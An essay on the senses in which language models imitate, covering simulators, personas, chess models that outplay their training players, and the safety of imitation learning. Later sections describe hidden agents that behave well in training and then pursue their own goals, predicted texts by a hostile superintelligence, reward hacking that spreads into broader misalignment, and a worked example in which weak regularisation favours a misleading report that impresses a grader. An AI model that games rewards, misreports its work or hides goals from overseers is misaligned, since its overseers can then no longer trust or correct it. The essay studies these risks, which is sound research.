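The agent that added up half of the rows and reported the sum as the total revenue wrote a sentence that any accountant might have written, but an accountant with all the rows would have reported a different total. Whether the agent imitated an accountant depends on what has to match, and people who argue about language models often mean different things by imitation. The Tallybook bug report can illustrate at least four of these meanings.

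### Four senses of the word

The first is matching documents, which means giving every document the same probability as the document process does. A model that matched the Tallybook forum would produce mentions of slow exports, quotes from maintainers, wrong means and moderators' notes as often as they appear on real pages, regardless of who or what wrote each part.

Copying the author is a different kind of imitation. The user typed 11.9 in the second row because the screen showed 11.9. If it had shown 14.1, the user would have typed 14.1, and so would a copy of the user. Developers mean this kind of imitation when they clone a driver's behavior. In the bug report, it covers only the lines that the user chose.

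Psychologists have a stricter notion of imitation, which requires copying the steps. Michael Tomasello, who studies how apes and children learn from others, distinguishes imitation from emulation. An imitator copies how someone else reaches a goal, while an emulator notices what changed in the world and gets the same result in any way that works. In one of Tomasello's examples of emulation, a young chimpanzee sees its mother roll over a log and eat the insects underneath. It learns that there are insects under the log, which it would also have learned if the wind had rolled the log.

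Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello (1993) showed chimpanzees and two-year-old children how to pull in an object with a rake-like tool. Some watched an efficient method and others a clumsy one. The children tended to copy what they had seen, even when it was clumsy, while the chimpanzees' methods didn't depend on the demonstration. On the bug report, the user may have found the mean of 12.33 by adding three timings and dividing by three. A model that reaches 12.33 by narrowing down a range of plausible values is emulating the user. (In computing, "emulation" usually means nearly the opposite, a detailed copy of how a system works inside.)

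Finally, imitation can mean acting a part, which is producing what a character would say without being that character. An actor could complain convincingly about a slow export without having used Tallybook.

| Sense | What success on the bug report requires | What next-token training does |
|---|---|---|
| Matching documents | Generated pages have the same mix of complaints, timings and edit notes as real ones | Gives the lowest loss exactly here |
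| Copying the author | The second timing is whatever the user's screen showed | Comes close only if the prefix contains what the user knew |
| Copying the steps | The model finds the mean the way the user did | Doesn't score the steps |
| Acting a part | The complaint reads like an annoyed user's | Teaches this when the prefix makes the part clear |

Of the four senses of imitation, the training objective guarantees only matching documents, and only for a model that reaches the lowest possible loss. Real models approach matching documents and can approach copying the author too. But if the prefix lacks the facts needed to copy the author, further training on the same kind of text won't supply them.

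The loss depends only on the probability of the next token, so two networks that reach the same probabilities by different routes get the same score. Copying a person's steps may still be the most efficient way to predict that person, as Kulveit argued. Some pages also include the steps. If the user had written "37.0 / 3 = 12.33", a model trained on such pages would learn to write out the division. But it would learn how people present their working, and they usually leave out the false starts.

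A model that can match documents needs little else to act a part. When the prefix shows that an annoyed user is writing, the best prediction of the next words is also a good performance of an annoyed user.

### Predictors and simulators

Yudkowsky calls models predictors because their training asks them to match documents. He would be surprised if they ended up thinking the way humans do, since predicting text is a different task from being a person. A commenter who works in biology accepted that "predictor" is literally accurate but found it little help in guessing what a model will do. Someone who thinks of the model as an imitator can at least guess that it will struggle with an obscure, modified algorithm, because few people have written anything like it online.

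The pseudonymous writer janus proposed the word "simulator" for language models in 2022. Astral Codex Ten explains that the model determines how texts play out according to the rules of language and genre, much as physics determines how events play out. At each step of a rollout, the model applies the same rule to a slightly longer prefix. Janus calls the people, programs and places that appear in the resulting text "simulacra".

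The distinction matters when a model gets something wrong, because the error may come from the character that the prefix set up rather than from a limit of the model. Similarly, we attribute a failed exam to the student, although the laws of physics governed everything the student did. Astral Codex Ten retells janus's story of a user who got a dumb answer from a model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and then got a smart one.

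This view covers the lines of the bug report that nobody chose. One of janus's examples is the year in a timestamp, which is a fact about the world rather than the action of anyone with a goal. Like the physical world, a simulation can contain agents along with clocks and weather. Its agents can be foolish, and janus argues that a better predictor needn't produce more capable ones. A model good enough to predict a brilliant villain can also predict an incompetent one, or two characters with opposite aims in the same scene.

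janus also rejects the idea that the model is an agent whose one wish is to play its parts well. Such an agent might steer a conversation toward text that is easy to predict, or resist being switched off because it could then predict nothing. But next-token training never samples the model's text and scores what happens as a result, so it has no direct way to reward that behavior. In janus's view the model plays roles, but there is no evidence of a player behind the mask.

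Some readers took this to mean that the network contains a copy of the physical world, which it runs forward to find out what somebody will type. janus later wrote that the essay mostly made obvious claims and that most people who found it controversial had misunderstood it. Another commenter explained the mistake. The text changes from step to step, and the network supplies the rule by which it changes. Whether the network represents the state of the Earth is a separate question. A third participant suggested calling language models "behavioral" simulators, which reproduce a process's output, rather than "procedural" ones, which also reproduce its workings. Tomasello distinguishes emulation from imitation in much the same way.

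One critic thought the word "simulator" now explained very little, because AlphaZero also plays games forward, move by move, and so would count as one too. A defender answered that a base model can at least try to take over one of Magnus Carlsen's games partway through and go on playing in his style, while AlphaZero can't because its training favors moves that win.

Another defender offered a rule of thumb for base models, which is to work out what real process most probably produced the text so far and expect the model to write whatever that process would write next. The defender admitted that the rule fails when the next text is the prime factors of a large number. The critic added that no real person knows as much as a large model, so for many texts there is no such process. Still, the rule seems a fairly good first guess, as one would expect for a model trained to match documents.

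### Agents, roles and personas

Andreas made a narrower claim in the same year. A model can infer from a text what sort of person probably wrote it, including that person's beliefs and goals, and the inference then shapes the words the model generates, much as an intention shapes a person's words. Andreas stressed that the models of 2022 did this unreliably. In the bug report, the inferred author would be an annoyed user who blames version 2.4. The server clock has no beliefs or goals, so a model needs something else to predict the time in the header.

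Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot's side of a conversation as role play, which lets people say that the character knows or wants something without saying the same of the network. They also adopt janus's vocabulary and suggest that the model keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one, and that this range narrows as the conversation continues.

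Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object before the first question and sticks to it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have chosen one. If the player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits its earlier answers, but it may name something else if the player regenerates the reply.

In this game, a model can match the documents without copying the author. Suppose eight objects fit the answers and people choose them equally often. In a collection of finished games, people reveal each object one time in eight, and so does a well-trained model, so the two sets of records look the same. But if we could rewind one game and ask again, the person would name the same object every time, while the model's second answer would match its first only one time in eight. A corpus contains no rewound games, so training on it can't penalize the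 difference. A model that wrote its object down in private notes before the first question would behave like the person.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply these ideas to assistants. They propose that next-token training teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Further training on conversations then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. They don't claim the idea is original, and they are unsure how complete it is. Anthropic's short summary, *The persona selection model*, gives the example of Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Presumably nobody trained Claude to say this, but most of the characters it learned from had bodies.

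An experiment that Marks and colleagues cite comes closer to a test. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. Training had contained no examples of Pangolin doing so for a behavioral clone to copy, so the model behaved more like an actor working from a description of the part.

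In another experiment, training a model to put security flaws into code made it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared when researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, although the code itself was essentially the same. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Someone who adds security flaws unasked is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is following instructions.

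Mistakes that no person would make are harder for the persona account to explain. Some assistants have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while solving much harder problems correctly. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the underlying model, just as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write characters who are wrong about it too. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any unhuman behavior, so the account would be more convincing if its proponents specified in advance which mistakes to expect.

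They also ask whether anything other than the character has goals. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own aims. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, training might add a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If that mechanism always chose whichever character kept users talking, the whole system would pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

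Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers. The model continued the sentence as if it were part of a notebook file, adding lines that specified the programming language and its version, and wrote no poem. A base model might well do the same, and Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

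In the other observation, a user's message offers one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and stops just before the result. One task is a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred in earlier tests, and the other is a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the message with the result that leads to the dice problem 88 percent of the time and with the other result 1 percent of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 variations, whereas the base model typically gave each result about 50 percent. If the coin is fair and only the two possible results are counted, Claude's probabilities give an expected loss of about 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even guess.

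So further training made the model worse at matching documents, even in a passage where the user is speaking. The Assistant's preferences had affected the prediction of the user's words. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations give much reason to prefer one view over another, and it isn't clear whether the cause is an actor, a mechanism for choosing characters or a leftover habit.

### What people would say and what will happen

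Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, compare language models with writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. They call the models powerful engines of cultural transmission and say that children, in contrast, also make discoveries by trying things out.

To compare the two, they asked children, adults and several models how to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is associated with compasses but doesn't help, while a teapot has nothing to do with drawing but has a round base one can trace. Children and adults were good at choosing the useful object. The models generally did worse, although they were better at judging which objects go together. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the distinction holds up better. In the bug report example,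 a model that writes a table of timings passes on the kind of timings users have found, but it hasn't run the export.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. People have a model of the world, but in his view a system doesn't acquire one by mimicking what they say. He added that the next token is only what the language model should say, whereas a model of the world would predict how the world responds to what the language model does.

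This is a fair description of training on the user's prose, but it is wrong about the elapsed time in line 9, because the next tokens there are a program's response to a command. Models trained on many such records learn to predict the results of running code, and Othello-GPT learned the rules of Othello from lists of moves that nobody had chosen in order to win. But a corpus contains only the events that somebody recorded and published. That was why the best text-only model put the probability of a slow export at about one half when only 1 run in 100 was slow.

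Sutton's objection is stronger when a model needs to know the results of its own actions. The corpus shows what happened after other people acted, usually with knowledge that isn't in the text. Agents that train on the real output of their own commands get part of what he asks for. An ordinary deployed model doesn't, because its parameters don't change when a result differs from its prediction.

Andrej Karpathy, who co-wrote the early study of quotation cells, replied in October 2025. He agreed that language models depend heavily on a finite supply of human data but thought Sutton's comparison with animals was misleading. A zebra can run soon after birth, so it can't have learned to run from its own experience. Evolution prepared its brain, and Karpathy regards next-token training as a crude substitute for evolution that gives a network a starting point for later learning. He thinks the result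 is a different kind of intelligence from an animal's and calls it a ghost, a statistical distillation of human documents.

The reply supports the usefulness of language models but doesn't show that they can predict events. A distillation of documents would contain people's words and whatever events the documents record, so Karpathy's picture is consistent with the evidence from program outputs. His picture doesn't establish how well such a model would predict events that nobody has written about.

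### Reasoning in order to predict, or via predicting

A model that gets a hard question right may have reasoned about the question in order to predict what a person would write. Or it may have predicted the steps of a person's thinking and done no other reasoning. Both are compatible with matching documents, but only the second would copy the person's steps.

Suppose a forum user averages the same three timings as in the bug report but tends to lose a digit when adding. A model that works by predicting the user would go through the same faulty addition and arrive at, say, 12.23, without ever calculating the correct mean. A model that reasons in order to predict would work out 12.33 and then adjust it for the user's typical mistake. Both could give 12.23 the same probability, so their loss on the page would be the same. If a probe could read 12.33 from the network's activations while the model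 was writing 12.23, that would be evidence that the model reasons in order to predict.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang found something similar in an experiment on beliefs. When a character had missed an event, probes could often recover both what had really happened and what the character believed. But the stories stated the truth outright, so the model didn't have to work it out.

The critic of the simulator view expects models to do a lot of reasoning that the character doesn't, as human actors do. An actor in a historical film thinks about the period and notices which scenes will be hard. If the character has to solve a problem, the actor may first solve it with modern knowledge, then invent a way for the character to find the answer. The critic also points to Yudkowsky's example of pages that print a hash before the text it was computed from, where replaying the writer's steps would not help a predictor.

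The distinction is less sharp for models that write out long working before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the prefix from which the model predicts the next, so some of the reasoning takes place in the predicted text, whatever the network does between tokens.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A model trained to predict chess players' moves can play better than any of those players, which one might not expect if it could reason only by predicting particular people. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on games between players below a certain rating. A model trained on players rated up to 1,000, who are weak amateurs, played at about 1,500 when its sampling temperature was almost zero. A model trained on players up to 1,300 also became stronger than anyone in its data, but one trained on players up to 1,500 did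 not.

Sampling at a low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely moves. Sampling at temperature τ raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally among six mistakes.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
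| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |

At a temperature of 1, the model plays like the population and blunders as often as it does. At lower temperatures it favors the most common moves, as a vote would. When most players get a position wrong in different ways, the best move can still be the most common one. Different players may find the right move in different positions, so the model doesn't need any single player to be good throughout, and it ends up with a policy that none of them had. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, in which the lower temperature helped a great deal.

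So the stronger play comes from departing from the process that produces the documents. It matches real games between weak players less well, since those contain many more blunders, and it doesn't copy any one player either.

Voting works only if the mistakes are scattered. In the chess record with the old trap, White went wrong by taking an undefended pawn, a natural move. Suppose half of all players take it, 30 percent play the best move, and two other moves get 10 percent each. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of falling into the trap rises to 69 percent and that of playing the best move falls to 25 percent. Stronger players probably make fewer scattered mistakes, which may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 gained too little to overtake them.

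Averaging is enough to explain the result, so it doesn't show that the models reasoned beyond what their players could do. Better evidence would be a strong move that the model chooses in a position where almost none of the players find it. If the model regularly chose such moves, and no more common habit of those players explained them, it would have to be working something out about chess itself.

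janus had argued more generally that imitation isn't limited by the best demonstrator, because a learner can draw on the structure that all the records imply together. The example was Decision Transformer, which janus described as reaching top results after training on random behavior. A researcher who had run such experiments on simulated robots replied that, with random records alone, the method achieved only 4 percent of its performance with expert records. Weak chess players are at least trying to win, so their better moves tend to be more popular than their individual mistakes. If all the moves in a position were equally common, lowering the temperature would change nothing.

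## What the difference means for learning human values from text

Some researchers think that copying ordinary people is a good way to build a safe AI system, because nobody has written down everything people care about in a form that a machine could follow. An accountant whose boss asks for lower costs won't sell the customers' bank details, even if the boss never ruled it out. A machine that copied the accountant wouldn't sell them either, and nobody would have to state the rule. But a base model predicts documents instead of copying an accountant, and accountants wrote only some of those documents.

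### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a program trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let everyone die. Training makes an advanced imitator hard to distinguish from a human. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be easy to distinguish, so anyone who expects such a catastrophe has to explain how training could fail so badly.

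Cohen and Hutter reply to six explanations of how an imitator could become dangerous. David Krueger suggested in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a program trained to copy human decisions would probably learn something like the planning behind them. As Cohen and Hutter present the worry, "achieve the goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve the goal as a person would", so the imitator might learn the simpler rule and seize control of the world to make sure it achieves its goal. They answer that the simpler rule fits the recorded behavior badly because no person has ever pursued a goal that way.

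In another explanation, a hidden agent inside the network imitates people well during training so that training leaves it alone, then pursues its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training the agent's only useful job would be to approve the imitation, which doesn't require an agent. Further training would tend to replace the agent with something that improves the predictions. They admit that this reply depends on how the network is built, and they have less confidence in it than in arguments that hold for any design.

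The argument is only about extinction, so it supports only part of the hope. People commit fraud, torture each other and wage war, and a faithful imitator of people in general would sometimes do the same. The fact that nobody has taken control of humanity is also weak evidence, because nobody has had the chance. The argument rests mostly on the claim that few people would want everyone dead.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

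An imitator that is still learning can make a mistake no person would make, and outside a simulator it can't restart from before the mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for this situation. It keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. At every step, it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

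Suppose a customer complains and two candidates are left. One gives "refund" probability 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator refunds with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.3 and asks with the remaining 0.2. As the answers rule out candidates, the remaining ones agree more often and the imitator asks less often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4 percent of requests, since clients need a restaurant in three steps out of eight. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

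They prove that, with high probability, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's while its questions become rare. They also prove that an event which would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This is attractive for safety, because nobody has to list the bad events in advance. The numbers are less encouraging. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the bound on questions is

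expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where w is the initial weight of the true model and α is the cutoff for counting a candidate as a leading one. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 4.8 trillion. Since θ³ is never above 1, the bound rules out nothing during the first 4.8 trillion steps. The travel agent example went far better than this worst case.

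### Checking the assumptions against a base model

The guarantee depends on conditions that a recorded person can meet and a web corpus mostly can't.

| Condition | One trusted person | Base model on web pages | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known demonstrator | The person | The document process | A chosen set of demonstrations |
| Actions recorded separately from observations | The person's choices | Every token is an action | A loss mask, if the data have labels |
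| The learner sees what the demonstrator saw | Possible with good records | Rarely true | Recording the person's observations |
| Someone who can answer questions | The person | Nobody | A person on call |
| A candidate that matches the demonstrator exactly | Doubtful | Much more doubtful | Nothing, though a narrow task helps |

A loss mask selects which tokens the model learns to produce, but developers also need to choose demonstrators worth copying, as they do when they write example answers for fine-tuning. Doing both on a labelled conversation comes fairly close to cloning a person. On the Tallybook page, though, a mask based on labels would miss the "2.4" that a moderator inserted into the user's sentence.

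Neither method gives the model the demonstrator's observations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. The two-lever machine violates this assumption, because the expert knows the task and so wins more often than the model does with the same lever. Example answers by a doctor who has examined the patient have the same problem, even if the doctor wrote every word with great care.

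The last condition is realizability, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call a main weakness of their results. Any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They hope that a close approximation would also keep bad events rare, but they have not proved it.

Cohen and Hutter's simpler argument doesn't require all these conditions, but it requires the training data to consist of human behavior. Language models now write or edit a large share of web pages, so a model that is indistinguishable from the process that produces those pages is not necessarily indistinguishable from a human.

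### Forecasting texts by dangerous machines

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show, with the camera standing for the process that produces documents. They doubt that simulating one author at a time would be enough for a large model, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

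One proposal is to give such a predictor the start of a document that capable humans would plausibly have written, such as a report on a hard research problem, and read the continuation. But the most probable source of an impressive document may not be human. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990 and almost certainly from a computer by 2022.

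Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million probability that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists and would plant exactly the document in the prompt. The hostile AI accounts for about 0.1 percent of the model's prediction if humans would produce such a document with probability one in a thousand, but 99.9 percent if that probability is one in a billion. The model can make this prediction without having seen text by such an AI or being superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was trying their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would.

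They also describe a small example of a model attributing text to a machine. A version of GPT-3.5 continued an essay about the future of AI and ended by saying that an AI writer had written it. When they asked for the author at the top of the essay, the model gave a human name. This version had already been trained further as an assistant, which may have made it more inclined to mention AI, so the example is weak evidence.

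Copying one trusted person avoids this risk, because a more ambitious request doesn't change who the demonstrator is. But Hubinger and colleagues see no reason for a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. A predictor can forecast the work of people more capable than any in its corpus if the prompt implies that such people exist, but its ability to infer a new author also means it can infer a dangerous one.

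They consider several remedies and find problems with each.

| Remedy | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Use only outputs that a program can check, such as formal proofs | Few useful outputs are of this kind, and hostile text could still influence its readers |
| Describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, for instance after a disaster at the chip factories | The model may conclude that a hostile AI already exists and faked the description |
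| Train only on older documents | This gives up useful data and forecasts of the future |
| Describe a world where developers build AI by a safe method | Somebody has to know a safe method already |
| Run many short forecasts in parallel | Each extra forecast may add another chance of predicting a hostile AI |
| Remove AI-written text from the corpus | Missed text undoes the lesson, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write for it |
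| Ask only for work that humans could plausibly do | This gives up anything beyond human ability |

Removing AI-written text is hard because detectors miss some of it. Asking the model for less capable work is the most reliable of these remedies, and Hubinger and colleagues accept some version of it. They think careful prompting might extend the safe range from what a typical human could do to what any conceivable group of humans could do, but no further. Despite this limit, in 2023 they considered this approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

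A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a model forecasts a fall in a share price, investors may sell in response and cause the fall. Next-token training doesn't determine whether a model will take this effect into account, because the model's predictions never influence the documents it trains on.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether documents about AI affect how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the amount of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models are small, and the results aren't direct evidence about superintelligence. But they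 support the basic mechanism, in which a model acting as an AI draws on the descriptions of AIs in its training text.

Cohen and Hutter discuss an extreme version, in which an imitator continues a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world. They answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so could only describe the plot in general terms. That seems right for world domination, but a story about an AI that deletes its owner's files could easily contain a working command, and an agent's software might run it.

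### What a corpus contains about values

A forum can contain a rule against insults, several insults, a thriller in which a charming villain threatens people, and moderators' notes about deleted comments. A person could learn a lot about the community's values from this text. A model with low loss on the text has to capture much of the same information, because people's reactions to an insult depend on those values.

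But the model learns the frequencies of published text, which may match neither how users behave nor what the rule requires. Suppose 10 of every 100 replies are insulting and moderators delete 8 of those. Of the 92 replies that remain, 2 are insulting, so the best predictor writes insults about 2.2 percent of the time. Someone copying the users would write them 10 percent of the time, and someone following the rule would never write them. If each deletion leaves a notice, the model also learns that moderators object to insults, even though the deleted text is missing from the corpus.

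People's stated principles are easy to predict, but people often don't follow them. Records of conduct are selective too, since people are more likely to write about unusual kindness or cruelty than about an ordinary day at work. A fictional villain's threats count toward the loss just as a stated principle does, even if the author wants readers to hate the villain. A model can therefore learn from other characters' reactions that a threat is wrong, and still write an equally convincing threat when the prefix calls for one.

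A model learns from the corpus what people value, and the prefix determines whose values shape the next words. Fine-tuning on example answers is meant to make one set of values apply whatever the prefix. Whether it does so has to be judged from the model's behavior, because a model could explain the values without acting on them.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares six language models' stated values with the actions they choose in particular situations. In one example, about health in Nigeria, a model's stated position was against valuing social power, but it then chose an action that expressed that value. All six models had substantial gaps, which varied with the value, the culture and the topic. The term "value-action gap" comes from research on people, who also often fail to act on their stated values, so an accurate predictor of people should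 reproduce some of the gap.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes tests on 4,941 scenarios in which models stated their values, reasoned about the situation and then wrote dialogue. In both commercial and open models, the dialogue consistently departed from the stated values, even after explicit reasoning. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than correcting the reasoning beforehand. Both sets of experiments rely on hypothetical situations, and choosing an option or writing dialogue is different from taking an action that has consequences.

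*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task, became misaligned more broadly. Standard alignment training then made them behave safely on prompts that resembled chats, but they remained misaligned when they worked as agents. The researchers could prevent the broader misalignment with documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behavior.

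The difference probably arises because alignment examples are mostly conversations, so a model learns what a good assistant says in a conversation. That would be a familiar failure of behavioral cloning, which doesn't ensure that a model will act well in situations missing from the demonstrations. A model acting as an agent at a terminal may have seen few demonstrations of anyone declining to run a command.

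### Human ability as a ceiling

The next-token objective keeps rewarding skill beyond the human level, and even cloning can produce a player better than any of the players it copied, as the low-temperature chess models showed. Imitation therefore may not limit a system to human ability. Such a limit would be reassuring, since no single human could overpower everyone else.

Researchers who want very capable systems see the supposed ceiling as a drawback. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a cautious reinforcement learning agent that, like the travel agent's imitator, consults a human mentor less and less often. An imitator could be expected to match the mentor, so the main reason to prefer the cautious agent is that it might do much better. The proof that it can do better covers only a toy case, and the rest of the argument is informal.

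The ceiling matters less for deployed models than it did. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text had become an academic question, because developers also train models with reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. Developers train such agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible, and Cohen and Hutter think the agents pose a serious extinction risk. They want regulators to treat these agents differently from imitators. Most current assistants fall between the two, since they are trained first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning.

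A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, called the base policy. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the base policy. Hubinger and colleagues cite a proof by Korbak and colleagues that this training approximates Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior. Under the penalty, the best policy gives an output x the probability

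π(x) ∝ base(x) × e^(reward(x)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent can write an honest report, with base probability 0.99 and reward 0, or a misleading one that impresses the grader, with base probability 0.01 and reward 1. At β = 1, the misleading report's probability rises to 2.7 percent. At β = 0.1 it rises to 99.6 percent. With a strong penalty the model stays close to what it learned to predict, and with a weak one it does almost entirely what the reward favors.

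Even if the result is still a predictor, developers may not know what it now predicts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training for helpfulness, which could produce a model that predicts a helpful AI or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful. Both would earn the same reward.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents if the base policy only predicts what a trusted person would do. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, a Bayesian predictor leaves some probability on unlikely actions in unfamiliar situations, and a reinforcement learning agent will exploit them. Suppose a trusted person would take some harmful action with probability one in a trillion, but a predictor that has never seen the situation gives it one in a thousand. An agent that takes the action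 for certain then incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats, compared with 27.6 under a perfect model of the person. A large enough reward would outweigh the smaller penalty.

The proposed replacement, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", builds on the imitator that gives each action the lowest probability any of its leading candidates assigns it. In the unfamiliar situation, some candidates would give the harmful action almost no chance, so the imitator would too, and it would ask for help instead. This requires a trusted person to ask, which next-token training on a finished corpus doesn't provide.
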